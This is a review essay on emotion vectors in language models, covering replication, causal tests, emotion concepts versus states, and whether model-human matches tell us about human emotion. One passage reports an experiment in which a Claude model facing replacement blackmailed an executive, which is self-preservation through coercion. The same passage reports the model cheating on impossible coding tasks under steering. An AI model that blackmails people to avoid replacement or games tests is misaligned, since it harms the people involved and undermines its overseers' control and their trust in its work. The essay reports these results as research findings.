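*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) shows that much can depend on procedural details that researchers often leave to an appendix. Jeong extracted vectors for 21 emotion labels, including "neutral", from 12 models and used rank correlation to compare the models' tables of similarities between those vectors. When he used one procedure throughout, the correlations between tables from five model families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

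He then compared two procedures that both extract vectors from text the model itself generates. They differed in eight ways:

- five prompt templates or one
- ten samples or one
- always choosing the likeliest next token or choosing with some randomness
- up to 256 tokens of text or up to 100
- the activation from the middle of the text or from its last token
- the middle layer or the layer that best separated the emotions
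- with or without the format used for chat
- subtracting a neutral average or the average over all emotions

The two procedures produced almost unrelated tables, with correlations of 0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two studies of the same model could therefore both report extracting emotion vectors from generated text and still disagree almost completely about which emotions are similar.

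Jeong's comparison is probably close to a worst case. Jeong changed all eight settings together, so nobody knows which ones matter. The number of samples is probably one of them. With one text per emotion, the difference between "sad" and "guilty" may be mostly the difference between two particular stories, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over 1,200. Jeong's paper also describes one condition inconsistently. The text says that it used 8-bit numbers and was the same as another condition, but a figure caption gives 16-bit numbers, and the two supposedly identical conditions have different correlations with a third.

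The high agreement between model families could also come from the passages, since all the models read the same ones and those for "afraid" and "anxious" may share vocabulary. A static-embedding baseline could test this. Jeong raises three other possible sources of the shared geometry, and says he cannot tell whether it comes from the training objective, overlapping training data or the English language.

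### Preregistration, held-out emotions and causal tests

Researchers have three main replies to these criticisms. One is preregistration, which means recording predictions and analyses before having the data. Hollowell registered the main measures for his six Gemma 2 models, with a predicted direction and usually a minimum size for each effect. After seeing the results, he could not switch to a layer or word list that fit his predictions better. Some predictions failed. For example, he expected the first component to explain more variance in larger models, but it explained less. Preregistration prevents selective reporting but does not remove a confound that is part of the registered procedure, such as having Claude write every story.

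Hollowell also tested whether one model's emotion vectors can predict another's. He divided the 171 emotions into five groups and used four of the groups to find the rotation and overall scaling that best mapped one model's vectors onto the other's. He then applied this map to the emotions in the fifth group and checked whether each landed nearest to its own vector in the second model. Across all 15 pairs of models, only one emotion in one pair did not. When he randomly reassigned the target vectors 10,000 times, none of the reassignments did as well as the real pairing.

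The match is too strong to be chance, but word statistics can explain it. Static embeddings passed the same test with no errors. In a harder version, the two models' vectors came from stories on different topics, and a simple comparison of the words in the stories matched 88% of the emotions correctly. Hollowell reports that this was as good as the models' own vectors and accepts that it limits what the test can show. The result is also limited to six models from one family, Gemma 2.

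Causal tests are a stronger reply, because word statistics alone cannot show that a model uses a direction. Khan and colleagues took eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models and removed them while the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative:

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

The columns of Q are orthogonal directions that span the same space as the emotion directions, and β sets how much of the activation's component in that space to remove. For comparison, the researchers removed random spaces with the same number of dimensions. An activation usually has a larger component along emotion directions than along random ones, so removing both completely would be unfair. They therefore chose β for each tweet so that both removals changed the activations by about the same amount.

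On 600 tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model and by 1.10 points more in the larger, or about 14 and 7 extra errors. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The removals were matched in size, which also kept them small and may partly explain the modest losses. Khan and colleagues call these tests exploratory and say that they do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. The models may instead use a direction for positive and negative sentiment that overlaps with the emotion directions.

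The steering experiment on Claude's preferences found a larger effect and has a built-in control. Sofroniew and colleagues added each of 35 emotion vectors at the same strength. Some, such as "blissful", raised the scores of the steered activities, while others lowered them, by 303 points for "hostile". General disruption would not produce opposite effects. The effect of steering with each vector also correlated at 0.85 with how well its readings had tracked preferences before steering. However, valence could explain most of this pattern, so the experiment is better evidence for a valence direction that Claude uses than for 35 distinct emotions.

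### Which results survive

In the table, "open" means that the evidence so far does not settle the matter.

| Result | Compared with word statistics | Compared with random or shuffled controls | With other texts or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence axis | Partly survives: static embeddings reach about 0.5 and later layers 0.7 to 0.8 in Gemma 2 | Survives | Survives changes of writer, word list and model, but not at every layer |
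| Arousal axis | Survives on the second component; open for other components | Survives in Gemma 2 | Does not reliably survive: it varies with the word list, layer and writer |
| Emotion families | Barely survives: static embeddings give similar families | Open: needs a comparison with points that have no gaps | Joy, anger and fear survive; many borders do not |
| Held-out emotions recovered across Gemma 2 models | Does not survive | Survives | Survives a change of topics, but so does a comparison of words |
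| Probes that recover 28 emotion labels | Open: telltale words may be enough | Survives: the probes far exceed chance on unseen comments | Open beyond Reddit comments |
| Sparse autoencoder features for emotions | Open | Doubtful: partly random dictionaries also yield features that are easy to label | The concentration of fear does not survive a change of dictionary |
| Steering with appraisal vectors | Open | Survives general disruption; open for overlap with emotion vectors | Open: one small model |
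| Steering Claude's preferences | Survives: the activities' wording stays the same | Survives: vectors of equal strength have opposite effects | Open: one model |
| Removing RoBERTa's emotion-related units | Open | Survives random units; open for units that vary as much between prompts | Mixed results from similar tests on newer models |

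## Whether models represent emotion concepts or have emotional states

According to Ekman, fear starts quickly and is soon over. If Claude only represents the concept of fear, the activation of its "afraid" vector will rise and fall with the text it is processing, so the timing can't be evidence for or against Ekman's claim. The same problem affects tests of appraisal theory as an account of how emotions arise, and of the constructionist claim that people turn bodily sensations into emotions. Researchers can use a system that only represents emotion concepts to test theories about those concepts, such as Russell's circumplex of emotion words, but they need a system that has emotional states to test theories about emotional states.

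### Vectors that change what Claude does

A representation that changes behaviour is a better candidate for an emotional state than one that a probe can merely detect. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering shifted Claude's preferences among 64 activities. They measured these preferences by having Claude choose between the activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, then converted the choices into Elo ratings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities with higher ratings tended to have lower readings on the "hostile" vector (a correlation of −0.74) and higher readings on the "blissful" vector.

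On the Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that leads another by d points is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The average gain of 212 points from "blissful" would therefore raise a 50% chance of being chosen to 77%, and the average loss of 303 points from "hostile" would lower it to 15%.

Valence could explain most of these results, but it cannot explain a later experiment. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Mild steering with "desperate" raised this to 72%, and the same amount of "calm" lowered it to 0%. "Happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less common, despite their opposite valence. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted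 the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one of these transcripts, Claude cheated without any visible sign of desperation.

The vectors therefore influence decisions as well as emotional wording. But knowledge of emotions could have the same influence in a model that doesn't have emotions itself. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head. Their results for the base model fit this reading. It had not been trained to play Claude, yet its preferences were much like Claude's, except that it was less averse to harmful activities.

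### Whose emotion the vectors track

The emotion vectors are not tied to Claude in the way that a person's fear belongs to that person. They seem to follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight user messages that called for a reply in a different mood, such as one from a user who is nervous about AI. They took readings at the end of each message and again at the colon just before Claude's reply. The two sets of readings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11), and those at the colon better predicted the emotional content of the reply's first 20 tokens (0.87 compared with 0.59).

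Earlier text still affects the readings. In one test, a user said their marriage had been going well in one version and badly in another, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both. In the later layers, the "happy" reading stayed higher throughout the description in the version where the marriage had been going well.

The researchers also extracted vectors from dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another set, almost at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the human or the AI, and the same pattern appeared when the speakers were just "Person 1" and "Person 2". A high reading on "afraid" therefore doesn't show that Claude is afraid, because a frightened user or fictional character produces it too. These results are the strongest evidence that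 the vectors represent concepts, though Sofroniew and colleagues cannot rule out a separate pattern for Claude's own emotions that their methods missed.

### The search for a lasting state

Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, a tendency psychologists call emotional inertia. *SCoPE* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions in conversation, summarises research showing that people's past emotions predict their later ones but fade over time.

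Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude by training a probe for emotions that a speaker may not show. The probe had to choose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the speaker does | Probe accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
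| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The probe failed on ordinary documents, and Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. These figures therefore may not show that Claude keeps track of a speaker's emotion even when it is hidden.

Sofroniew and colleagues leave open the possibility that Claude has a lasting state. A linear probe would miss a state that the activations encode nonlinearly. The information might also be in the keys and values, two lists of numbers that each layer stores for every token. When processing later tokens, the model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens to draw on and takes information from their values. It can therefore look up earlier information, such as bad news, whenever it becomes relevant, whereas a brain has to maintain a state through continuing activity. For this reason, they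 doubt that persistence is the right standard for language models.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes on two small models to identify the emotion in a user's message from the model's activations during its reply. The emotion was still detectable up to 400 tokens into the reply, with anger and fear lasting longest. However, the user's message remained in the model's context throughout, and the reply itself can reflect the user's emotion. If a model is still apologising to an angry customer 200 tokens later, a probe can detect the customer's anger from the apology. Zhang and Zhong say that their results do not imply that the model feels an emotion.

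### "Functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions". They mean that Claude behaves in ways modelled on people influenced by an emotion, and that its representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. The term does not imply that Claude feels anything, that its mechanisms resemble those of a brain, or that any emotion persists in its activations.

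In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends a functional definition by comparing emotion to memory. People experience remembering, but a laptop has memory in the sense that it stores and retrieves information. Rust still prefers another term for what Claude has, and uses "emotion equivalents".

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the word "functional". They argue that emotions have two functions, interpreting situations in context and reorganising processing in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and affects which memories people form. They don't think an emotion requires a body or conscious feeling. In their view, a threatened crowd can have a collective fear because its attention also narrows and its decisions speed up.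 Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence of interpretation in Claude but no evidence of reorganisation, and conclude that it has learned to represent emotion concepts.

Sofroniew and colleagues also interpret their results as evidence about concepts, so the two teams disagree less than their wording suggests. Their dispute is over whether a concept that changes behaviour should be called a functional emotion.

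Goldenberg and Gross infer the lack of reorganisation from the model's design, in which the computation has the same structure for every token. They did not measure it. But the connections in a person's brain also stay much the same during fear, while the activity passing through them changes. In a language model, how much one token draws on another depends on their activations, so adding an emotion vector could narrow attention. The model cannot use less computation on a single token, but it can write fewer tokens of reasoning before it acts.

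Transcripts from Claude's training provide a hint of such an effect. Sofroniew and colleagues found the "unsettled" and "paranoid" vectors active while Claude repeatedly rechecked its answers, but this is only a correlation. To test for reorganisation, researchers could steer with the "afraid" vector and measure how much attention the model gives to threatening words and how long it reasons before deciding, then compare the results with those for unrelated vectors of equal strength.

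### Uniform vectors and variable brains

Goldenberg and Gross also argue that Claude's fear vector is too consistent to be an emotion. They cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Kristen Lindquist and colleagues, which combined hundreds of brain-imaging studies and found that no emotion consistently and specifically activated its own brain regions. If fear varies so much between people and occasions, a single fear vector looks more like knowledge of what the word means than like the emotion itself.

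An emotion vector is an average, so it can be stable even if the activations it averages vary greatly. Suppose half of all fear stories have an activation of (1, 5), after subtracting the average over all emotions, and the other half have (1, −5). The two activations point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92, and each has a similarity of only 0.20 with their average, (1, 0). Yet if two teams each drew 1,200 stories at random, their fear vectors would typically have a similarity of about 0.98, even though neither vector would closely resemble the activation for any individual story.

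Individual texts vary a great deal. In the study by Iyer and colleagues, most pairs of Reddit comments with the same emotion label fell into different clusters. Much of this variation may come from the comments' topics, but it shows that an average can be usable even when the individual texts differ.

The evidence from brains is also disputed. Barrett and Westlin (2021) describe a century of argument over whether emotion categories have firm boundaries in nature. A meta-analysis of active regions can miss finer patterns within those regions, and classifiers sometimes find them. In the scans of 16 people described earlier, a classifier identified the intended emotion more often than chance, but clustering without labels grouped the scans differently. These results suggest that instances of an emotion share something but also differ considerably. Some of the variation in human studies is between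 people, and studies of a single model have no equivalent.

Even a clear difference in variability would not distinguish concepts from states. Goldenberg and Gross cite *More than labels* for the variability of emotion in the brain, but it used only emotion words, so it is a study of concepts. Barrett, whose work they also cite, thinks that people assemble emotion concepts afresh for each situation, so concepts should vary too if she is right.

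*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), another response to Sofroniew and colleagues, is a philosophical paper that defines an emotion as a region or path in a system's space of possible activations, rather than a single direction. The system's position in that space depends on appraisals, social relations and bodily regulation, among other things, and occupying that position must alter later processing. This definition allows instances of the same emotion to differ, but a language model has no body to regulate.

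*The Concept Is Not the State*, a blog post by a writer trained in affective science, argues that Sofroniew and colleagues have found concepts and mistaken them for something more. But it points out that Claude assembles its emotional responses from learned concepts to suit the context, which is how constructionists think human emotions work. The post calls this correspondence exact. That goes too far, because in Barrett's theory people use concepts to make sense of bodily sensations, which Claude doesn't have.

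### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

If a model has a state, two copies that have read exactly the same words might behave differently because they are in different states. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, created this situation in seven open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their method had four steps:

1. They built a valence vector by subtracting average activations on passages about distress, dread and similar states from those on passages about contentment, relief and the like.
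2. Without any steering, the model wrote six short descriptions of each of two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2".
3. The model processed the same text again. This time, the researchers added or subtracted the valence vector during the passages about one zone, which changed the stored keys and values but not the words.
4. They turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

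They measured preference as

margin = ln p(steered zone) − ln p(other zone)

and compared the margin with and without steering in step 3. For example, if steering changed the probabilities from 50% each to 73% and 27%, the margin would rise from 0 to about 1.

In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other one. Stronger steering had a larger effect. Random directions and directions for other contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, had much smaller effects. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed. Most of the models could still repeat the original descriptions word for word, so steering had not simply corrupted their memory of the text.

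This is good evidence that hidden valence can affect a later choice. But when the researchers rewrote the descriptions so that someone called Maya visited the zones, steering during her visits affected the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. The ratios between the two effects in the three models tested were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. In a second experiment, with both visitors in the same conversation, steering during the model's visits affected its choice somewhat more than steering during Maya's. Steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model mainly attaches the valence to the place. A model that represents "Zone K7 is pleasant" need not be in a pleasant state, just as someone can know that a restaurant is good without enjoying a meal at that moment.

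The effect was almost absent in the base version of one model, OLMo-2-32B, and emerged mainly when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence direction was already in the base model and hardly changed. The base model may therefore have represented valence without that representation affecting its behavior. But it also barely responded to openly pleasant or unpleasant descriptions, so it may just have been bad at the task.

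In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave the trained version of OLMo a tool that removed steering, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. But the steering also affected what the model wrote, and the model could read it. Gloomy answers in its context could lead an assistant to reset the setting even if it isn't in an unpleasant state, so this behavior is weaker evidence of such a state than similar behavior in an animal would be. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this experiment cannot separate the effect of the text from that of hidden activations.

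### What would show a state

No result would satisfy everyone, because researchers disagree about what an emotion is. In a published dialogue, Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett note that scientists cannot agree even on whether conscious experience is central to emotion. Adolphs defines emotions by their functions, and Barrett replies in *Functionalism cannot save the classical view of emotion* (2017) that his approach keeps the assumptions of the classical view she rejects. A more modest aim is to find a change in a model's processing that lasts, affects many abilities at once and does not depend on rereading whatever caused it.

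A simple formula illustrates what it means for a state to last:

new state = 0.8 × old state + 0.2 × emotion of the current message

If insults have pushed the state to −1 and the next three messages are neutral (0), the state recovers gradually, to −0.80, −0.64 and −0.51. A system without memory would return to 0 at the first neutral message. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) reports this contrast in a language-model agent. With a programmed state of this general kind, the agent recovered over time from hostile messages, and its condition depended on what had happened before. A version that recalculated its emotion at every turn showed neither effect. The researchers built this state in, so the result does not show that ordinary language models have one.

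In ordinary use, everything in a model's activations comes from the text, so no state could be independent of what the model has read. But researchers can separate the aftereffects of an event from the model's ability to attend to it. They could give a model bad news followed by a long neutral passage, then delete the stored keys and values for the news and keep those for the passage. Berg and Kaiser cite work by Sauers and colleagues in which brief steering left emotional traces detectable hundreds of tokens later, so the passage's keys and values might well carry some trace of the news.

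The researchers would then give the model unrelated tasks, such as choosing between gambles, interpreting ambiguous sentences and recalling lists of words. A fact about the news might affect one of these tasks, but a state like sadness should affect all of them in a recognisable pattern. Equally surprising but unemotional news should not have the same effect. The effect should also be clearly stronger when the news is about the model's own character than when it is about Maya. For valence, Berg and Kaiser found no consistent difference between these cases in one experiment and only a modest one in the other. If a model passed this test, researchers could measure how quickly the state begins and fades, and compare the timing with what Ekman says about fear.

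## Whether a match with a model is evidence about human minds

A match between Claude's emotion vectors and people's ratings of pleasantness is evidence about Claude. Researchers need a further argument to draw conclusions about people as well, and they use three. A model can prove that something can be learned from text, its agreement with people can independently support a psychological theory, or the model can serve as a working hypothesis about how people process emotion.

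### Proof that text can teach something

Some linguists argued that nobody could learn grammar from examples without inborn knowledge of language. Language models then learned it from text, and *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) says they have "already overturned" claims that certain grammatical knowledge is impossible to learn from the statistics of language. RoBERTa's success at recognising emotions in Reddit comments extends the argument to emotion.

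This argument works even if the model doesn't resemble a person. If someone claims that no learner could do something, one learner that does it refutes the claim, however strange its methods. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) defends the use of language models on these grounds, even if their internal structure has nothing in common with human cognition. It adds that the value of such a proof depends on how credible the model's situation is as a version of ours.

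Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, points out that a model's success shows that its training was sufficient for an ability, but its failure does not show that something else is necessary, because a newer model may succeed. For example, GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree of emotions, but the Llama models learned one from text, so GPT-2's failure did not show that text is insufficient.

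The argument also does not establish how people learn. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates the claim that grammar is unlearnable in principle from the claim that children could not learn it from the language they hear. Language models refute the first claim, but they do not directly refute the claim about children, because they typically receive orders of magnitude more language than a child does and do not learn by interacting with people and objects.

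Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) accept in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* that models contradict the claim about what is possible in principle, but think this has no straightforward implications for people. They compare studying a language model to understand human language with studying a Cessna to understand how birds fly. A Cessna proves that flight is possible without flapping, which is worth knowing if someone has denied it. For emotion, the equivalent proof is sound, but few people deny its conclusion.

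### The same speakers twice

Other researchers treat agreement between a model and people as support for a theory. Du and colleagues mapped film clips using models' judgments of which clip was the odd one out. Emotion categories were mixed with general scales such as valence in 15 of the 30 components of the language-only model's map, and in 13 of the 30 for the model that processed the clips themselves. They call their results "compelling support" for Cowen and Keltner's theory, in which gradients connect the emotion categories.

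The best argument for treating a match as evidence about human minds is that it counts against the idea that valence is only a product of how psychologists write questionnaires. Psychologists choose the words and scales, and their choices may create the structure they find. Nobody tells a language model to look for valence while it learns to predict text, and its training text comes from far more people than any laboratory could recruit. If valence came only from the questionnaires, there would be little reason to expect it in the model.

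When a model's vectors for emotion words match human ratings, the match may show only that both reflect how people talk. The people who wrote the training text and the people who rated the words speak the same language and share much of the same culture. Suppose that shame and embarrassment were completely different feelings, but English speakers habitually used the two words in similar situations. Raters would judge the words to be similar, and a model trained on English would give them similar vectors. Anyone who concluded from this agreement that the feelings are similar would be wrong.

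The training text also includes web pages and textbooks that explain Russell's circle and list Ekman's basic emotions, and some may contain the ratings that researchers compare with the model. Ong raises the general problem that a model may have memorised the answers to a psychological experiment if the task appeared in its training data.

The shared source is a smaller problem for Russell's original circle, which describes judgments about words, than for Ekman's theory, which describes evolved responses. Writing is evidence about those responses only to the extent that people describe them accurately.

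### How far a match should move belief

Bayes's rule makes the objection exact. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that valence organises people's emotions. If it does, she expects to find a valence axis in a language model with probability 0.95. If it does not, she still expects to find one with probability 0.90, because people write about good and bad things whatever the structure of their emotions. (These figures are invented, but even static embeddings contain some valence.) After finding the axis, her belief in the theory should be

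P(theory | axis) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.51

The result has moved her from 50% to about 51%. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. A ratio of 1 would leave her belief unchanged. The table also shows a prediction that separates the two possibilities better:

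| Result | Probability if the theory is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence axis found | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| No valence axis found | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Discriminating prediction succeeds | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 80% |
| Discriminating prediction fails | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 20% |

She would need 26 independent findings with a ratio of 1.06 to raise her belief as much as one successful discriminating prediction would. But findings from different language models are not independent. Once she knows that Claude has a valence axis, she should expect one in Gemma 2 whether or not the theory is true of people, because both models learned from human writing. The repeated findings of valence in 2026 are therefore good evidence about language models, but they add hardly any evidence about people beyond what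 the first finding provided.

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models. Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit between a theory and data shows little by itself. Readers also need to know what the theory rules out, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, and whether the theory could have fitted any plausible result. Their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* adds that a fit is meaningful only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. By that standard, finding valence in a language model means little, because few researchers would have expected it to be absent.

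A memory experiment could test whether people organise emotions by valence and arousal alone or also by blame. Suppose human ratings of valence and arousal place anger exactly as close to fear as to contempt. Anger and contempt usually involve blaming someone, while fear often does not. Participants read stories about angry, frightened and contemptuous characters that never name the emotion, and a week later they try to remember which story each of several sentences came from. If people organise emotions by valence and arousal alone, they should confuse the angry stories with the frightened ones about as often as with the contemptuous ones. If blame matters too, they should confuse the angry stories with the contemptuous ones more often.

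The stories would have to be equally similar in other ways, such as their settings and vocabulary. But people seldom write about which stories they mix up, so this result would be less likely than a word rating to repeat what is in the model's training text.

### A model as a working hypothesis

Researchers can also treat a language model as an initial hypothesis about how people infer emotions, then test it. The model can make predictions about almost any story, and researchers can freely alter the model's parts. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of sensory experience does not automatically disqualify a model, because the role of that experience in human meaning is still disputed. If two models represent concepts differently, new human data should eventually show which one describes people better.

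The risk is that researchers will take a good match as proof that the guess was right. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstruct a common argument from neuroscience:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what people do.
2. The model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

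The argument is valid, but few scientists would accept its first step if they considered what it implies. Some image-recognition networks give answers that correlate with people's on ordinary photographs, but call a panda a gibbon after someone changes the photograph in ways people cannot see, so they clearly do not do what people do. Guest and Martin say that researchers usually respond to such failures by adjusting the network instead of questioning the first step.

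Different mechanisms can also produce the same result. A sundial and a quartz watch agree about the time, but examining the sundial would not show how the watch works. Likewise, a model and a reader may both classify a character as feeling guilty, even if the model relies on patterns of words and the reader imagines being in the character's place.

Another objection comes from linguistics. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) cites work by Danny Fox and Roni Katzir, who argue that language models fail to distinguish what is correct from what is likely. A similar confusion could affect research on emotion. If a model gives "sad" a high probability after a story about a funeral, that probability reflects both how sad the mourners probably are and how often writers mention sadness at funerals, and a psychological theory has to separate the two.

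Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, propose a more limited role for a language model, as a stand-in for a theory of human learning that nobody has fully worked out. Like the model, the theory would assume no built-in linguistic knowledge, but it would differ from the model in other important ways. They think this could be useful but say that the help is "quite limited" at present.

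### Comparisons with brain activity

Brain scans might seem to avoid the problem of the shared source, because brain activity is not a verbal report. Du and colleagues reported that the map produced by the model that processed the film clips matched viewers' brain activity better than maps based on people's own ratings of the clips did. In some places, its match was up to 160% as strong as the best human map's. They conclude that rating scales distort the structure of emotion and that similarity judgments capture the brain's version of it more faithfully.

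They ruled out some simple explanations. The model also matched the brain better than a map that combined people's ratings on 34 emotion categories and 14 general scales, so its advantage was not merely due to each human map containing only one kind of rating. Compressing the human ratings into 30 components did not noticeably worsen their match to the brain. The pattern was consistent across all five viewers.

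However, Du and colleagues simulated the human similarity judgments from people's ratings. They worked out which two of three clips had the most similar average ratings and treated the third as the odd one out. The comparison therefore changed both the judge and the task, since people rated the clips and the model compared them. If the same model had also rated the clips on the human scales, the researchers could have checked whether the task made the difference. It would be better still for people to make some of the comparisons, which Du and colleagues recommend as a next step.

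Visual similarity could also explain the model's advantage. Two clips of puppies evoke similar feelings, but they also look alike, and both the model and the viewers processed the images. Human ratings of "adoration" or "fear" leave out most of what a clip looks like. The model's advantage appeared partly in high-level visual cortex and in an area that responds to motion, but also in regions associated with understanding other people. A useful control would add measurements from an ordinary vision network to the human ratings and test whether the larger model's emotion judgments still improved the match.

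The choice of clips could matter too. In one of their two analyses, Du and colleagues kept only the clips whose brain responses a statistical model predicted best. They give the number of these clips as both 100 and 1,000. If those predictions came from the multimodal model's own map, the selection would have favoured that model. Their other analysis, which tried to predict the activity at each point in the brain, showed a similar trend.

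Choi and Weber compared their V-shaped emotion maps with EEG recordings from 123 people who watched 28 clips meant to evoke nine emotions. They report similar structure in the models and the recordings, but add that this "does not constitute evidence of shared cognitive encoding". Nine emotions form only 36 pairs, and any two systems that respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant clips would match on many of them. Similar averages could also hide variation between instances of the same emotion, which Goldenberg and Gross emphasise in their discussion of the brain.

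### What blind people and patients show

Whether or not models resemble people, it matters how much of people's emotion knowledge comes from language. One way to test this is to study people who have never seen a face. In *Embodied language of emotions*, Giraud, Marelli and Nava (2023) telephoned 95 Italians who were blind or visually impaired and 31 who were sighted, and asked where in the body they felt each of 15 emotions. They counted how often each group mentioned each of 14 body parts, such as the hands or belly. The groups largely agreed, with correlations above 0.79 between every pair.

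They then used a simple language model, trained on Italian text, to measure how closely each emotion word was associated with each body word. These associations correlated with people's answers as follows:

| Group | Correlation with word associations |
|---|---|
| Sighted | 0.29 |
| Blind from birth | 0.38 |
| Blind from later in life | 0.37 |
| Visually impaired | 0.40 |

Giraud and colleagues conclude that blind people rely more on language to make up for what they cannot see. But their two analyses gave different results about which groups were closer to the language model than sighted people were. One showed significantly higher correlations for all three groups with impaired sight. The other, which accounted for the same emotions and body parts recurring throughout the data, showed a clear difference only for people blind from birth.

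The correlations could also have other explanations. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the answers. Blind people feel their hearts pound as sighted people do, so they could agree with sighted people without learning anything from language. Expressions such as "cold feet" may exist because people noticed the sensation and talked about it. The study is good evidence that people don't need sight to learn where emotions are felt, but weaker evidence that they learn it from words.

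Research on colour shows more directly that agreement can have different sources. Du and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues, who found two kinds of colour knowledge in the brain. Knowledge derived from language appeared in both blind and sighted people, but knowledge in perceptual regions appeared only in sighted people. A blind person and a sighted person might therefore agree that orange is more like red than blue, even though the sighted person has a second kind of knowledge about these colours. If people can agree for partly different reasons, a match between a person and a language model is even weaker evidence of a shared process.

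Giraud and colleagues summarise a 2014 study in which Lindquist and others asked patients with semantic dementia to interpret facial expressions. The disease gradually destroys knowledge of concepts. The patients could still tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, but they could not tell anger, disgust, fear and sadness apart, even in a task that required no emotion words. This supports the constructionist claim that people need concepts to see specific emotions in faces. The study does not isolate the role of language, because the disease damages conceptual knowledge of every kind, including knowledge that people may have gained by seeing and doing things.

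The patients' pattern resembles one in language models, where broad valence is more prominent than the differences between similar emotions. Gradually damaging a model to see whether valence again lasts longest would be a weak test. Valence is usually the largest difference among emotions, so almost any damaged system would lose the smaller distinctions first, and the expected result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A prediction about which specific emotions patients confuse at each stage of the disease would be more informative.

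Comparisons between languages also suggest that emotion categories are partly learned. Lindquist and colleagues describe an experiment in which English speakers and Herero speakers from the Himba people of Namibia sorted photographs of faces into piles. The English speakers made fairly separate piles for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness and neutral faces. The Herero speakers sorted the photographs differently but agreed with one another, so they had probably understood the task. But the two groups differ in much more than language, so the experiment cannot show that words caused the difference.

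### What text leaves out

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to rate 4,442 words, including "flower" and "justice", on the same 18 scales that thousands of people had used to rate them. Seven scales were general, such as valence, arousal and size. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned movements of body parts such as the hands or legs.

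For valence, the correlation between average human and model ratings was 0.90 for GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, and 0.93 for GPT-4, which had also learned from images. For arousal it was 0.64 for both. Xu and colleagues then compared the models with individual people and counted the cases in which a model showed no sign of agreeing with people less than people agreed with one another:

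| Kind of scale | Cases with no detectable gap | Total cases (scales × four models) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 16 | 28 |
| Senses | 4 | 24 |
| Movement | 2 | 20 |

All six of the cases involving the senses and movement came from GPT-4, and none from the two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM. Images seem to help, because GPT-4, which learned from them, improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales related to vision. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and images are unlikely to explain why it almost matched people in rating sensations inside the body. Google's Gemini also learned from images but did worse than PaLM on that scale.

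These inner sensations matter most for constructionist theories, and GPT-3.5 did poorly on that scale. It agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another, by 1.84 standard deviations. Text alone may therefore teach a model how good or bad something is much better than it teaches how that thing feels in the body.

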